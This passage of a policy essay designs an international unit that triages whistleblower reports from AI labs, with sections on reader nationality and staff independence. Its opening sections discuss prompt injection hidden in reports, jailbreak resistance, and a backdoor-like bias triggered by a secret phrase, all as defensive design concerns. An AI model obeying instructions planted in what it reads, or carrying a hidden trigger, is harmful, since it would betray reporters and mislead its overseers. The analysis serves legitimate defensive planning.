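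Filtering out such instructions is worth trying, but the unit should assume that some will work. It can limit the damage by giving the model one report at a time, with no internet access, no memory of other cases and no power to close or send anything. A successful instruction could then spoil the handling of one report but not expose another. A separate process should compare reports for duplicates and return only case numbers.

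### Releasing only a conclusion

A more ambitious proposal would remove human readers. Scher and Thiergart describe AI systems that would work with sensitive data and output only a non-sensitive result. They rated this as moderately feasible, within one to four years of their 2024 paper, but warned that sufficiently capable models might not be trustworthy. The systems would also need to be better at resisting jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model break its rules.

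For insider reports, the machine might read the engineer's message and attachments, output "credible", "not credible" or "unclear" along with a hall and a month, and erase everything else. Rival states would first have to agree on the model, the question and the permitted answers. Each would need proof that the machine was running exactly that model. Scher and Thiergart discuss secure areas of a chip that run only mutually approved code and hide the data from both sides, but caution that existing chips may not withstand attack by a well-resourced state.

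Even with proof that the right model is running, each state would have to believe that its rival had not hidden a bias in it. Nobody can yet establish this by inspecting the billions of numbers that make up the model. The states could build some confidence by testing the model together on thousands of invented reports, with each side trying to make the model favour it, but these tests might miss a bias that appears only in response to a secret phrase.

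The permitted questions would have to be fixed before any report arrived, because a state that could ask any yes-or-no question about the reporter could pick out one person from 200 with at most eight questions, by halving the list each time. There would also have to be a way to appeal, since an accused government will dispute a verdict whose evidence no longer exists. Keeping the sealed original for appeals would bring back the human readers, though only in disputed cases. An AI reader may be worth developing as a second opinion, but governments are unlikely to accept it soon as the only reader.

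### Dividing the work

For now, models can take over most of the interpreter's access and some of the specialist's, while people keep the decisions.

| Task | Model | Person | Errors the model catches | Errors the person catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Ranks messages | Skims the low-ranked pile | A true report that a tired reader skipped | A true report ranked too low |
| Translating | Two models translate separately | Interpreter checks disputed and decisive sentences | A sentence the interpreter softened | Slang that both models misread |
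| Finding duplicates | Suggests matching case numbers | Readers of those cases compare them | A link between compartments | A coincidence |
| Checking plausibility | Does the calculations | Specialist answers narrow questions | A slip in arithmetic | A wrong assumption about equipment |
| Redacting | Marks details; another model attacks the draft | Reader writes and approves the final version | Hidden file data and facts that a search could link | Details that colleagues would recognise |
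| Closing a case | Gives an opinion | Two readers decide | A true report that both readers want to close | A false report written to convince a model |

A model might sometimes replace the second reader. Suppose again that each reader has a 2% chance of working for a hostile government, and that the model catches nine out of ten improper closures. One reader and a model would then give a 0.2% chance of suppression and a 2% chance of disclosure, compared with 0.04% and 3.96% for two human readers. The model therefore suits the vague complaints for which a second human reader may do more harm than good. This advantage disappears if one maintainer can read what the model reads. If she is as likely as a reader to work for a hostile government, the chance of disclosure returns to 3.96%, and she could expose every report instead of one.

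## Which nationalities may read which reports

Even if models do much of the translating and checking, people still have to read every serious report, usually two people for each. Excluding nationals of the reported state would prevent an American from reading a complaint about an American laboratory, but a Chinese reader could still pass it to a government that would like to recruit the person who wrote it. Nationality is also only a rough guide to which government someone might work for.

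### Which governments to keep out

Barring nationals of the state that might punish a reporter from reading her report makes it more likely that nationals of a rival state, which might recruit her, will read it. A unit might have twelve readers: three Americans, three Chinese, two Britons, and one each from Austria, Brazil, Kenya and Uruguay. If software picks two of them at random, there is a 45% chance that at least one will be Chinese. If it excludes the Americans because the report is about an American laboratory, the chance rises to 58%.

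The reporter's own country can be a third danger. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that a large part of the AI industry's workforce are not US citizens, and that an employer can retaliate by ending its sponsorship of their visas. A Chinese engineer at a Californian laboratory could lose her right to stay in the United States if her employer learned that she had reported the laboratory. If the Chinese government found out, it could put pressure on her parents. If she were Indian, the government that could put pressure on her family would be India's, which has no part in the dispute.

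The unit often won't know where an anonymous reporter comes from, and if it asked, her answer would be one more detail that could identify her. Its web form could instead let her choose up to two countries whose nationals should not read her report. Software would apply her choice before anyone opened the file, and would then delete the choice. Without the limit of two, a hostile government could send in a false report and exclude one country after another until the only readers left were its own agents.

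### How well a passport predicts disloyalty

The best evidence for a nationality rule is that intelligence services look for compatriots to recruit, as Hungary's did in Brussels. A government can appeal to its citizens' patriotism and often has power over their careers and families.

In the Twitter case, a ban on Saudis would have stopped only one of Saudi Arabia's two informants, because Ali Alzabarah was a Saudi citizen but Ahmad Abouammo was an American. Other people have also spied for countries other than their own. Ana Montes, an American analyst at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for about 16 years before her arrest in 2001. Rainer Rupp, a West German economist at NATO headquarters, passed the alliance's secrets to East Germany from 1977 until 1989.

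Cases like these don't give recruitment rates by nationality. Nearly everyone Cuba could have recruited at the Defense Intelligence Agency was American, so the Montes case can't show whether a Cuban in the same job would have been a greater risk. A reader is probably at greater risk from her own government than from a foreign one, but nobody can say whether the risk is twice as high or twenty times as high.

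Citizenship can also be a poor measure of the ties that make someone easy to recruit or threaten. China does not recognise dual nationality, so an engineer who becomes Canadian normally stops being Chinese in law, though her parents may still live in Shanghai. A Uruguayan who spent ten years at a laboratory in Seattle and married there has a good deal to lose in the United States, even without an American passport. Conversely, someone may have inherited a passport from a country where she has never lived and knows nobody.

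A better rule would exclude a reader who holds or has held the reported state's citizenship, has close family there, or has recently worked for its government or laboratories. Similar rules make judges step aside from friends' cases. But the unit would need to know much more about its staff, who may not tell it everything. Citizenship is easy to check unless someone has built a false identity, as a Russian officer did over ten years to pass as Brazilian.

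### What each rule would achieve

The table compares five ways of choosing two readers from the twelve for a report about an American laboratory. It assumes, for illustration, that an American reader has a 6% chance of passing the report to the US government, a Briton 3% and anyone else 1%. A Chinese reader has a 6% chance of passing it to China, and anyone else 1%. The last two columns give, for each government, the chance that at least one of the two readers passes it the report.

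| Rule | Readers left | Possible pairs | Leak to the US | Leak to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nationality rule | 12 | 66 | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| No Americans | 9 | 36 | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| No Americans or Britons | 7 | 21 | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| No Americans, Britons or Chinese | 4 | 6 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| One American and one Chinese | 6 | 9 | 6.9% | 6.9% |

International organisations normally have no rule about which nationalities may read which reports. Article 101 of the *UN Charter* makes efficiency, competence and integrity the "paramount consideration" in hiring staff, and calls for "due regard" to recruiting from as many parts of the world as possible. A triage unit without a nationality rule would have the widest choice of experts and treat them all alike. But Article 101 is about hiring, so an inspectorate could follow it and still decide by nationality who reads a particular file.

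A nationality rule may also encourage more people to report, a benefit the table doesn't measure. An engineer deciding whether to report cannot judge how well the unit vets its staff, but she can understand a statement on its website that no one from her country will open her message. If more people report as a result, the rule may be worth having even if it prevents few leaks.

### Excluding the reported state's nationals

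The closest precedent is the Kosovo Specialist Chambers, a court in The Hague that tries crimes from the Kosovo conflict of 1998–2000 and its aftermath. Its defendants have mostly been former members of the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), a guerrilla force whose leaders went on to run the country. The court says its judges and staff are "international only" under a 2014 agreement between Kosovo and the EU. Detektor's *New court faces old problems in protecting Kosovo witnesses* (2021) describes the intimidation of witnesses in earlier trials and gives witness protection as a key reason for locating the court abroad and using foreign staff. JusticeInfo's *Mission impossible for Kosovo war crimes court?* likewise says the court has no staff from the region because of pressure on witnesses.

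The Kosovo Specialist Chambers accept job applications only from citizens of EU states, the United States, Norway, Switzerland, Canada and Turkey, which also fund the court. This rule excludes Kosovars and Serbs, but it also excludes Japanese citizens, who pose no danger to witnesses in Pristina. As worded, it would admit someone born in Kosovo who had since become a German citizen. The court may well need such people, since its official languages are Albanian, Serbian and English.

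The Kosovo Specialist Chambers did not exclude the nationals of friendly governments either. JusticeInfo reports that the United States had long opposed trials of KLA leaders at an earlier UN tribunal, yet the new court's first prosecutor was an American. The court's job notice *Witness Protection and Support Office Coordinator* allows even the official in charge of protecting witnesses to come from a contributing state outside the EU. It also requires an EU SECRET clearance or its equivalent, so the court does not rely on nationality alone.

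The court still had a serious leak. In September 2020 someone delivered confidential papers from the prosecutor's office, including details of witnesses, to a KLA veterans' association in Pristina, whose leaders showed them to journalists. The court convicted two of those leaders in 2022, but the public still doesn't know who took the papers. So a staff with no local nationals can still lose witnesses' names to the people those witnesses fear, although the rule may have prevented other leaks.

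The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, comes closer to addressing both of a triage unit's dangers. It would let one state request an inspection of another, but would bar nationals of both states from the inspection team, according to *On-Site Inspections*, a commentary on the Federation of American Scientists' website. *On-Site Inspections* says the bar is meant to keep the team objective and avoid apparent favouritism, not to protect informants. The requesting state could propose one of its nationals as an observer, though the inspected state could refuse that person. A triage unit should not copy this exception, because an observer in the reading room can remember as much as a reader.

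### Excluding allies as well

In the table, excluding Britons reduces the risk of a leak to the United States from 2.9% to 2.0%. It also raises the risk of a leak to China to its highest level so far, because three of the seven remaining readers are Chinese. The benefit depends entirely on the guess that a Briton is three times as likely as a Kenyan to help the US government. The guess is plausible, because British and American intelligence services share a great deal and a British reader might not feel she was betraying anyone.

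Deciding who counts as an ally is harder. NATO alone has 32 members, and excluding all their nationals, along with those of Japan, South Korea and Australia, from reports about American laboratories would rule out a large share of the world's machine-learning specialists. China has few formal allies, so the same rule would exclude hardly anyone from a report about a Chinese laboratory. China would probably welcome the exclusions for American laboratories, but the United States would object to having so few for Chinese ones. The rule would be more workable if it covered only governments that routinely exchange secret intelligence, but many of those exchanges are themselves secret.

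### Readers from states without major laboratories

Also excluding Chinese readers leaves the Austrian, the Brazilian, the Kenyan and the Uruguayan, who can form six pairs. If each is present on 80% of days, independently of the others, at least two will be present on about 97% of days (1 − 0.2⁴ − 4 × 0.8 × 0.2³), and the unit will lack a pair on about seven working days a year. Under the table's assumptions, this is the only rule that lowers the risk of a leak to both powers.

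The figures assume that these four remain as hard to recruit as before. Both powers would know that only four people read the reports they cared about, and could concentrate on recruiting those four. If this raised each reader's chance of working for a given power from 1% to about 2.5%, the reports would be about as likely to leak as with no rule. A citizen of a small country may also come under pressure, because her government may depend on one of the powers for trade, loans or defence.

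Libya also provides a precedent for choosing readers in the opposite way. When it gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, it turned out to have drawings and instructions for building a bomb. The IAEA's inspections there had to look international, not like the work of one or two hostile states. Even so, the agency's members agreed that two inspectors with suitable clearances, from two nuclear-armed states, would carry out the weapons part (Kelley 2023, *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*). The two viewed the designs and used what they learned to look for equipment that could have built the device. The agency largely lacked weapons expertise of its own, and people from countries that already had the bomb had less to gain from the drawings.

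An attachment containing a laboratory's training code raises the same issue as the Libyan drawings. An Austrian reader is less likely than an American to expose the reporter's identity, but Austria might have more to gain from the code. The unit can give the report's text to neutral readers and an extract from the code to a specialist from a country with comparable technology. That specialist should not come from the reported state, because its government could recognize an unusual file and check who had opened it.

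### Pairing rivals

Pairing an American reader with a Chinese reader is a good way to prevent suppression. The American might want to suppress a report about an American laboratory, but her Chinese colleague would have a strong reason to keep the case open. The two are also very unlikely to be secretly working for the same government, so a government that recruits one is unlikely to use that reader to recruit the other.

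Governments have long accepted inspection by the other side. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements and found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral cases. Argentine and Brazilian inspectors visit nuclear sites in each other's countries, and ABACC, the two countries' joint nuclear agency, says this keeps the results impartial. ABACC works jointly with the IAEA and had 98 inspectors in 2025.

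However, these inspectors measure things that both governments already know about, such as the amount of uranium in a store, and they have no informant to protect. If an American and a Chinese reader could both see an insider report, the government most likely to punish the reporter and the one most likely to recruit her would each have a chance of learning who she is. This rule is the worst in the table for confidentiality, at 6.9% for each side.

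Chennery and colleagues also found that institutions, rather than the parties themselves, ran 9 of the 13 mechanisms meant for challenges, but only 21% of all mechanisms. A challenge, which is a check prompted by suspected cheating, is the nearest equivalent to acting on an insider report. The sample is small and consists of treaty provisions, not inspections that took place. Still, it suggests that states have preferred a third party when they expected a dispute.

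Rival pairs would be more useful later in the process. An American and a Chinese official could jointly check that the unit had followed its procedures by looking at case numbers, dates and decisions, without seeing the reports. This might reassure both owners that the neutral readers were not suppressing cases, at much less risk to the people who had sent the reports.

### What happens when skills matter

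Counting readers by nationality alone overstates the number of suitable pairs. At least one of the two readers should understand machine learning, and at least one should know the reporter's language. Suppose six of the twelve are machine-learning specialists: two Americans, two Chinese, one Briton and the Austrian. All twelve read English. The three Chinese, one of the American specialists and the Kenyan read Chinese. The last column shows the number of pairs who together have both skills.

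| Report | Nationals excluded | Readers left | Possible pairs | Pairs with the skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American laboratory, in English | None | 12 | 66 | 51 |
| | Americans | 9 | 36 | 26 |
| | Americans, Britons | 7 | 21 | 15 |
| | Americans, Britons, Chinese | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Chinese laboratory, in Chinese | None | 12 | 66 | 36 |
| | Chinese | 9 | 36 | 11 |
| | Chinese, Americans | 6 | 15 | 2 |
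| | Chinese, Americans, Britons | 4 | 6 | 1 |

Under the strictest rule, the Austrian is the only specialist left for an American laboratory, so every usable pair includes her. A usable pair is available on about 79% of days, down from 97%. For a Chinese laboratory, the only usable pair is the Austrian and the Kenyan, who are both present on 64% of days.

If only the reported state's nationals are excluded, 11 usable pairs of readers remain for reports about China. Eight of them include the same American, because she is the only remaining reader with both skills. The rule is meant to protect Chinese reporters from their own government, but it would send most of their reports to a citizen of the country most interested in recruiting them.

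If the unit trusted machine translation enough to drop the language requirement, perhaps with an interpreter checking a few sentences, the strictest rule would leave three usable pairs for a Chinese laboratory, the same as for an American one. The main shortage would then be of machine-learning specialists, because the countries with large laboratories train and employ so many of them. Replacing the Brazilian with another Brazilian who was also a machine-learning specialist would raise availability for American reports from 79% to about 95%.

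Nationality rules also conflict with keeping the group of readers small. A unit of five with one American, one Chinese, one Briton and two others would have only one neutral pair, available on 64% of days. A unit of twelve avoids this problem, but if each person has a 2% chance of being a spy, it has a 22% chance of employing at least one, compared with 10% for a unit of five.

The unit could avoid this trade-off by hiring all five readers from states without major laboratories. They would form ten pairs, and at least two readers would be present on over 99% of days. Two or three of the five would have to be specialists, and the unit would probably have to pay well to find them or train people for a year or two before they read any reports.

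One report can also involve several countries. An American company might train a model in the Gulf with chips that a British subsidiary bought, and the engineer who reported it might be Indian. Excluding every nationality with a stake could remove most of the readers on a roster of mixed nationalities. The unit would have to work out which countries were involved before it chose the readers, using a menu on the web form or an offline model. Sending every report to the same neutral group avoids most of these decisions, though its members would still have to recuse themselves from cases where they had a personal tie.

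### Letting states object to named readers

Governments may ask for the same power over who reads reports that they already have over who inspects them. Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement (copy on the FAS website), the agency must get a state's consent before assigning an inspector to it. The IAEA gives the state 30 days to answer a proposal. If the state objects, either then or at any later time, the agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the agency's head can take the matter to its Board.

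The rules for chemical weapons inspectors are tighter. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires the inspectorate to send every member the names, nationalities and ranks of its proposed inspectors. A state has 30 days to reject any of them and need not give a reason. It can also object later, but that objection takes 30 days to come into effect, and a state that has been notified of an inspection cannot remove anyone from that team. It must also accept enough inspectors for the work to continue. The test-ban treaty has very similar limits.

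Iran has shown how much damage the looser version allows. In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors with rare knowledge of uranium enrichment. By the agency's count, they were about a third of its most experienced inspectors for Iran. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, condemned the decision but conceded that the safeguards agreement "formally permitted" it. Tasnim, an Iranian news agency, reported in *IAEA Inspectors Whose Designation Was Withdrawn by Iran Are French, German* that the move appeared to be a response to a step against Iran that France, Germany, Britain and the United States had sponsored at the IAEA. If so, Iran was punishing the inspectors' governments, regardless of what the inspectors had done.

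A triage unit would be even easier to disable. Under the strictest rule in the example, an objection to the Austrian would leave no qualified pair of readers for any report about an American laboratory. A government would also need a list of the readers in order to object, and it could use that list to choose people to recruit.

States also tend to object to people other than those a reporter should fear. The Jordan Times' *Iran says it will ban US experts from UN nuclear inspections* reported in 2015 that an Iranian deputy foreign minister said the nuclear deal excluded American and Canadian inspectors, because inspectors had to come from countries with diplomatic relations with Iran. Similarly, the US Code's *IAEA inspections and visits* denies entry, for certain IAEA inspections, to nationals of countries that the United States lists as supporting terrorism. Both governments wanted to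 keep out people from hostile countries. A reporter needs protection from people who might help the reported state, and its government would have no reason to object to them.

The usual argument for letting states veto inspectors is that inspectors enter a country and see its secret sites. Readers do neither, so the case for a veto over them is weaker. If the powers insist on one, the agreement could let each state make one or two objections when the inspectorate proposes to hire a reader. The state would have to give written reasons, and an independent panel could reject them. States should have no right to object once a reader has started work, because they could then be reacting to a report they had heard about.

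### What the choice of readers reveals

A nationality rule can reveal to the rest of the office which country a report concerns. Suppose half of the reports are about American laboratories and half about Chinese ones, and the unit excludes only the reported state's nationals. A colleague who sees a Chinese reader enter the reading room for a new case then knows that the laboratory is American. If the unit picks two readers at random from the remaining nine, their nationalities reveal the country 58% of the time. If the unit also excluded Britons from American cases only, the presence of a British reader would reveal that the laboratory was Chinese.

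Each country has only a few leading laboratories, so even without knowing who the reporter is, one of them might start reviewing its access logs if it were warned that an insider in its country had just written in. American readers could infer that a report concerned their country from a week in which all the other readers were busy, without watching the door.

The unit can let readers see only their own case lists and give them practice cases in quiet weeks. Choosing readers from the same group for every report is more reliable, because their nationalities then reveal nothing about which country the report concerns. Their skills can still reveal it. If the Kenyan reader is scheduled only when a report is in Chinese, her name on the schedule suggests that the report concerns China, so she should also read a share of the English reports.

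### Fairness to the staff

Using one neutral group would exclude the six American and Chinese readers in the example, and the two Britons, from the unit's most important work because of their nationality. Nearly all of them would be honest, even on the table's pessimistic assumptions. Some good candidates would refuse to apply on those terms.

A rule based on nationality can also create suspicion beyond the cases it covers. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme aimed mainly at economic espionage. It ended the initiative in February 2022 after civil rights groups and academics complained that it cast suspicion on people of Chinese descent. Matthew Olsen, the official who announced the decision, said he had found no bias in the department's cases, but that the programme had helped create a harmful perception of bias. An inspectorate could do similar harm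 if limits on who may read certain files led staff to distrust Chinese or American colleagues in general.

A rule that applies equally to every nationality with a stake is easier to defend than one aimed at a single country. The rule should limit access to raw reports without affecting pay or promotion. American and Chinese staff could still answer narrow technical questions, analyse other evidence and run much of the rest of the inspectorate.

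The rule can also protect the people it excludes. If an American is known never to see reports about American laboratories, her government has less reason to threaten or tempt her. If one of those reports leaks, she is not an obvious suspect. This works only if governments believe that the unit enforces the rule, and an occasional exception for a busy week would undermine that belief.

The inspectorate should put the rule in its staff regulations before it hires anyone. Employees of the IAEA and the OPCW can take complaints against their employer to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, and an inspectorate's staff would probably have a similar right. A published limit that a reader accepted when she took the job would be easier to defend before a tribunal than an exclusion her manager imposed when a difficult report arrived.

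## Keeping staff independent of governments

Choosing readers by nationality does little good if a government still pays them or decides what job they get next. An Austrian reader on leave from a ministry in Vienna may think of that ministry when a report is awkward for one of Austria's trading partners. A government can gain this influence without a spy, through an employee's pay, promotion, contract renewals or later career. It can also ask the inspectorate for an insider's name, and an official who values good relations may supply it.

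### UNSCOM's borrowed staff

UNSCOM, the UN arms inspectorate that Iraqi agents tried to penetrate, was also open to influence from the governments that supported it. It began in 1991 without a formal budget and took money, equipment and people from whichever governments offered them. Governments lent and paid almost all of its headquarters staff and inspectors, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

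Ewen Buchanan, who joined UNSCOM in 1995, told Yale-UN Oral History (2001) that he had already left the British Foreign Office when UNSCOM asked it to find somebody for a vacant post. A friend there offered him the job and said the Foreign Office would pay him. He said the UN paid salaries only to support staff, such as secretaries and travel clerks, though it gave inspectors in Iraq about $100 a day for hotels and other local costs.

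Crossette (1999) reported in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* that UNSCOM had no means of checking the experts it borrowed. Its American deputy head, Charles Duelfer, told her that when UNSCOM asked a country for three linguists, it didn't say where they should come from. He also said that the Red Cross has no chemical weapons experts. Anyone who knew how to make such weapons had probably worked for a government.

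Borrowing staff let UNSCOM send its first team to Iraq within two months. Many countries offered their best experts in the early years, but UNMOVIC found that they later tended to send less experienced people. Inspectors often could not return for follow-up visits, so their replacements spent much of their time catching up.

According to Crossette, countries that sided with Iraq wanted their experts to influence UNSCOM's work, though they usually had little success. In 1998 Russia and France added "political advisers" to the permanent staff, and colleagues from other countries believed the advisers' job was to watch and influence UNSCOM.

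### How American intelligence used UNSCOM

After Hussein Kamel's defection in 1995 showed how much Iraq had hidden, UNSCOM tried to work out how Iraq moved documents and equipment ahead of the inspectors, and asked governments for better surveillance equipment. The American operation grew out of this effort. The troops who did the hiding also guarded Saddam Hussein, so anyone who listened to them for clues about weapons would also learn about his security.

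*U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that in 1996 and 1997 UNSCOM inspectors carried commercial equipment that picked up the coded radio traffic of Saddam's innermost security forces. Couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis. *UN must 'act firmly' on US spy charges* (Irish Times) reports that an American device used in 1998 sent its data by satellite to the US National Security Agency, which passed only some of it back to UNSCOM. UNSCOM therefore depended on a member government to tell it what its own operation had found.

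Another operation apparently went on without UNSCOM's knowledge. American technicians installed equipment in 1996 to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. *The Washington Post* reported in March 1999 that they had also hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer points out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the interception had nothing to do with UNSCOM's task of finding banned weapons. Rolf Ekéus and Richard Butler, the two men who had led UNSCOM, denied knowing about it.

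In January 1999 American officials said that the inspectors had supplied intelligence, but called it a by-product of the search for weapons and denied any joint effort to overthrow Saddam, according to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999). In March a White House spokesman again acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence, but would not say whether it had told UNSCOM, as CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported. The information helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes on Iraq, according to press reports summarised by Arms Control Today.

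Buchanan thought the spying charges were unfair to thousands of decent colleagues and said he didn't know how much was true. But he agreed that it was impossible to stop inspectors from telling their governments some of what they learned.

Borrowed staff made the hidden antennas easier to install, because the technicians worked for the United States and nobody at UNSCOM could vouch for them. Putting the technicians on UN contracts would not have solved the whole problem, because the United States also supplied the equipment and helped decode the recordings. A triage unit that hired neutral readers but let a member state install its computers would have the same weakness.

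Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying since 1991, and after the December 1998 air strikes it refused to let the inspectors return. A UN panel led by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in December 1999.

### UNMOVIC's contracts and nationalities

UNMOVIC hired its headquarters staff on fixed-term UN contracts. It also trained a roster of outside specialists, who became UN employees on short contracts when it called them up. UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* (2003) explains that a small share of the money from Iraqi oil exports paid for all this, so the commission, unlike UNSCOM, did not have to ask governments for funds.

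Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told *Arms Control Today* in 2000 (*Anticipating Inspections*) that he wanted intelligence to flow only one way, from governments to UNMOVIC. A single officer would receive it, and no one else but Blix could see it unless the government that supplied it agreed.

Governments had less say over hiring at UNMOVIC. In October 2002, a British minister told Parliament that he knew of seven British nationals working there full-time, but that UNMOVIC had no duty to tell his government whom it employed (Hansard, 2002). That November, a UN spokesman said the UN would publish the inspectors' nationalities but not their names, as the IAEA recorded. A triage unit could copy both practices, but a list of its five readers' nationalities might be almost as useful to a spy as a list of their names.

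Mail & Guardian's *Blix will try to keep spies out of his team* (2002) gave these figures in November 2002, just before inspections resumed:

| Country | UNMOVIC team members | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 10% |
| France | 25 | 9% |
| Russia | 22 | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 13 | 5% |
| 40 other countries | 183 | 68% |
| Total | 270 | 100% |

The total is close to the 267 experts that UNMOVIC's *Eleventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002) lists on its roster. The report also lists 73 professional staff of 29 nationalities at headquarters. By the end of February 2003, UNMOVIC had 202 personnel from 60 countries in Iraq, including 84 inspectors.

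UNMOVIC differed less from UNSCOM than these numbers suggest. The Mail & Guardian described 44 countries as a threefold increase, but Crossette had reported that UNSCOM drew inspectors from more than 40. The two may have been counting different groups. The Mail & Guardian also reported that governments still provided about half of UNMOVIC's staff, although the UN now paid everyone. A specialist who took a short UN contract and then went back to an army laboratory was paid by the UN for a few months, but still had a career with their government.

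### Whether independence cost UNMOVIC its expertise

Phillips called it a huge mistake for UNMOVIC to choose inspectors for geographic diversity rather than expertise, experience and reliability, and quoted former UNSCOM inspectors who expected "a team of rookies". He also argued that UN employees would depend on headquarters for their jobs, unlike officials on loan from governments, and would have an interest in declaring inspections a success. The Washington Institute objected that the Security Council had given itself more control over UNMOVIC than it had over UNSCOM.

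Phillips was right that an employer has leverage too. UNMOVIC listed its chairman's power not to renew the contracts of staff who fell short as an advantage. But a chairman under pressure from a powerful government could use the same power against an honest reader, whereas an official on loan can defy the chairman and return to their own government.

The criticism about expertise is only partly convincing. UNMOVIC admitted it struggled to find some specialists, because very few countries had people who had produced chemical or biological weapons in bulk. But it kept perhaps a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff and gave every inspector several weeks of training. UNSCOM had given its chief inspectors three days of training and the others none.

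Phillips predicted that inspection plans were sure to leak. In its first three months, UNMOVIC carried out more than 550 inspections without notice, and its inspectors never saw convincing evidence that Iraq knew they were coming, according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). By contrast, Phillips cited a claim that only half a dozen of UNSCOM's 260 inspections surprised the Iraqis. However, UNMOVIC was judging its own work, and Iraq was under threat of invasion. After the invasion, an American-led search found no stockpiles of banned weapons, so Iraq probably had less to hide than in UNSCOM's day and less use for a warning. UNMOVIC's record is good evidence that UN employees could do the job, but not that they would have done better than UNSCOM against Iraq in 1991.

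Independence should matter more for a triage unit than it did for weapons inspectors. Inspectors in Iraq dealt with sites such as missile factories, but the unit handles reports from insiders, who could be arrested if a staff member talked to his government. The unit can also get expertise without giving up much independence by employing the readers itself and putting narrow technical questions to borrowed specialists who never see a raw report.

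### Soviet employees and loyalty to the state

Paying staff from the UN's own budget does not make them independent if their government controls the rest of their lives. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union generally let its citizens join the UN Secretariat only on secondment for a few years, and made them hand over part of their UN salaries. A US Senate committee estimated in 1985 that about a quarter of the Soviet citizens in the Secretariat were intelligence officers, but the committee was not neutral and nobody could check its figure.

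Officials could also work for a government other than their own. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat, was a UN under-secretary-general when he defected in 1978, and he had secretly been giving information to the CIA for some time. A unit that judged his loyalties by his nationality would have guarded against the Soviet Union while he was helping the United States.

Vladimir Yakimetz's case shows how little protection the UN gave seconded officials who broke with their governments. He applied for asylum in the United States in 1983 and resigned from Soviet government service. His UN supervisors thought well of him, but the UN let his contract lapse that December, on the ground that he had held it on secondment from Moscow. The UN's Administrative Tribunal accepted this, and the International Court of Justice declined to overturn the ruling in 1987. Colleagues thinking of refusing an order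 from Moscow could see that they might lose their UN jobs too.

Some officials regard loyalty to their state as part of the job. Wu Hongbo, a Chinese diplomat, headed the UN's economic and social department from 2012 to 2017. He said on Chinese state television in 2018 that a Chinese UN official must defend his country's interests where its sovereignty and security are at stake. As an example, he described having Dolkun Isa, a leader of the Uyghur diaspora, removed from a UN meeting. His remarks are weak evidence of what other Chinese officials think, but they show that an official can sign a pledge of independence, serve a full term and see no conflict between loyalty to the UN and loyalty to his country.

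### Comparing the terms of employment

The type of contract affects who has leverage over a reader and how many people will leave the unit knowing secrets. The last column shows how many people would hold a reader's post in the unit's first 20 years, assuming it has five such posts.

| Terms | Who can put pressure on a reader | Main advantage | Readers in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year secondment | Her government, through pay, promotion and recall | Experts arrive quickly | 50 |
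| Renewable contracts, seven years at most | Whoever decides on renewal, and her next employer | The inspectorate can drop poor staff | 15 |
| One seven-year term, then paid cooling-off | Her next employer, but less urgently | Nobody decides on renewal | 15 |
| Permanent post | Her managers, through promotion | She needs no next job | 5, if nobody leaves |

If each person again has an independent 2% chance of working for a hostile government, the chance that at least one reader does so over the 20 years is about 64% with secondments, 26% with seven-year terms and 10% with permanent posts. This makes permanent posts look safer than they are, because a government has far more time to find a weakness in someone who reads reports for 20 years than in someone who stays for two. If the risk grows in proportion to time served, the three options are about equally risky, since each adds up to 100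 years of reading.

Secondment is still the worst choice for a reader. Her government can recall her, block her promotion or ask about her work when she returns, and all of this can look like ordinary personnel management. Renewable contracts move much of that power to the inspectorate, but they come up for renewal every two or three years, and ambassadors will press their views on the manager who decides.

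The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, normally limits its professional staff to seven years' service, although it has made exceptions to keep or rehire experienced people. The limit brings in recent expertise and lets people from more countries serve. But an inspector whose term ends at 45 has to find another job, and her most likely employer may be the defence ministry or chemical company she came from. Someone reading insider reports under the same limit would have a reason to please her old employer in her last two years, when she would know the most.

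Paid cooling-off periods reduce this pressure. Former European Commissioners can receive 40% to 65% of their salary for up to two years after they leave, and for two years must tell the Commission before they take a new job. A triage unit could go further and pay former readers not to work for any government or major AI company. Harack and colleagues consider this restriction for people who examine sensitive AI data. If readers served seven-year terms and then received 80% of their salary for two years, this would add about 23% to the readers' wage bill (2 × 0.8 ÷ 7). That expense seems small compared with the harm of losing reporters' trust.

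A cooling-off period is hard to enforce, because the inspectorate can stop paying a former reader who breaks it, but a government can make up the lost income. The reader will also still remember the reports. The main benefits are that a government can no longer discreetly reward a reader with a job right after they leave, and that a reader who leaves honestly has time to find work elsewhere.

A secondment would suit neither the readers nor the identity custodian. A single seven-year term followed by a paid cooling-off period is probably best for readers, because their technical knowledge goes out of date quickly. The custodian needs little technical knowledge but holds many names, so a post until retirement with a full pension makes more sense.

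### The UN's ban on government instructions

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and forbids member states to try to influence them. UN staff regulations also bar employees from accepting pay, gifts or honours from a government.

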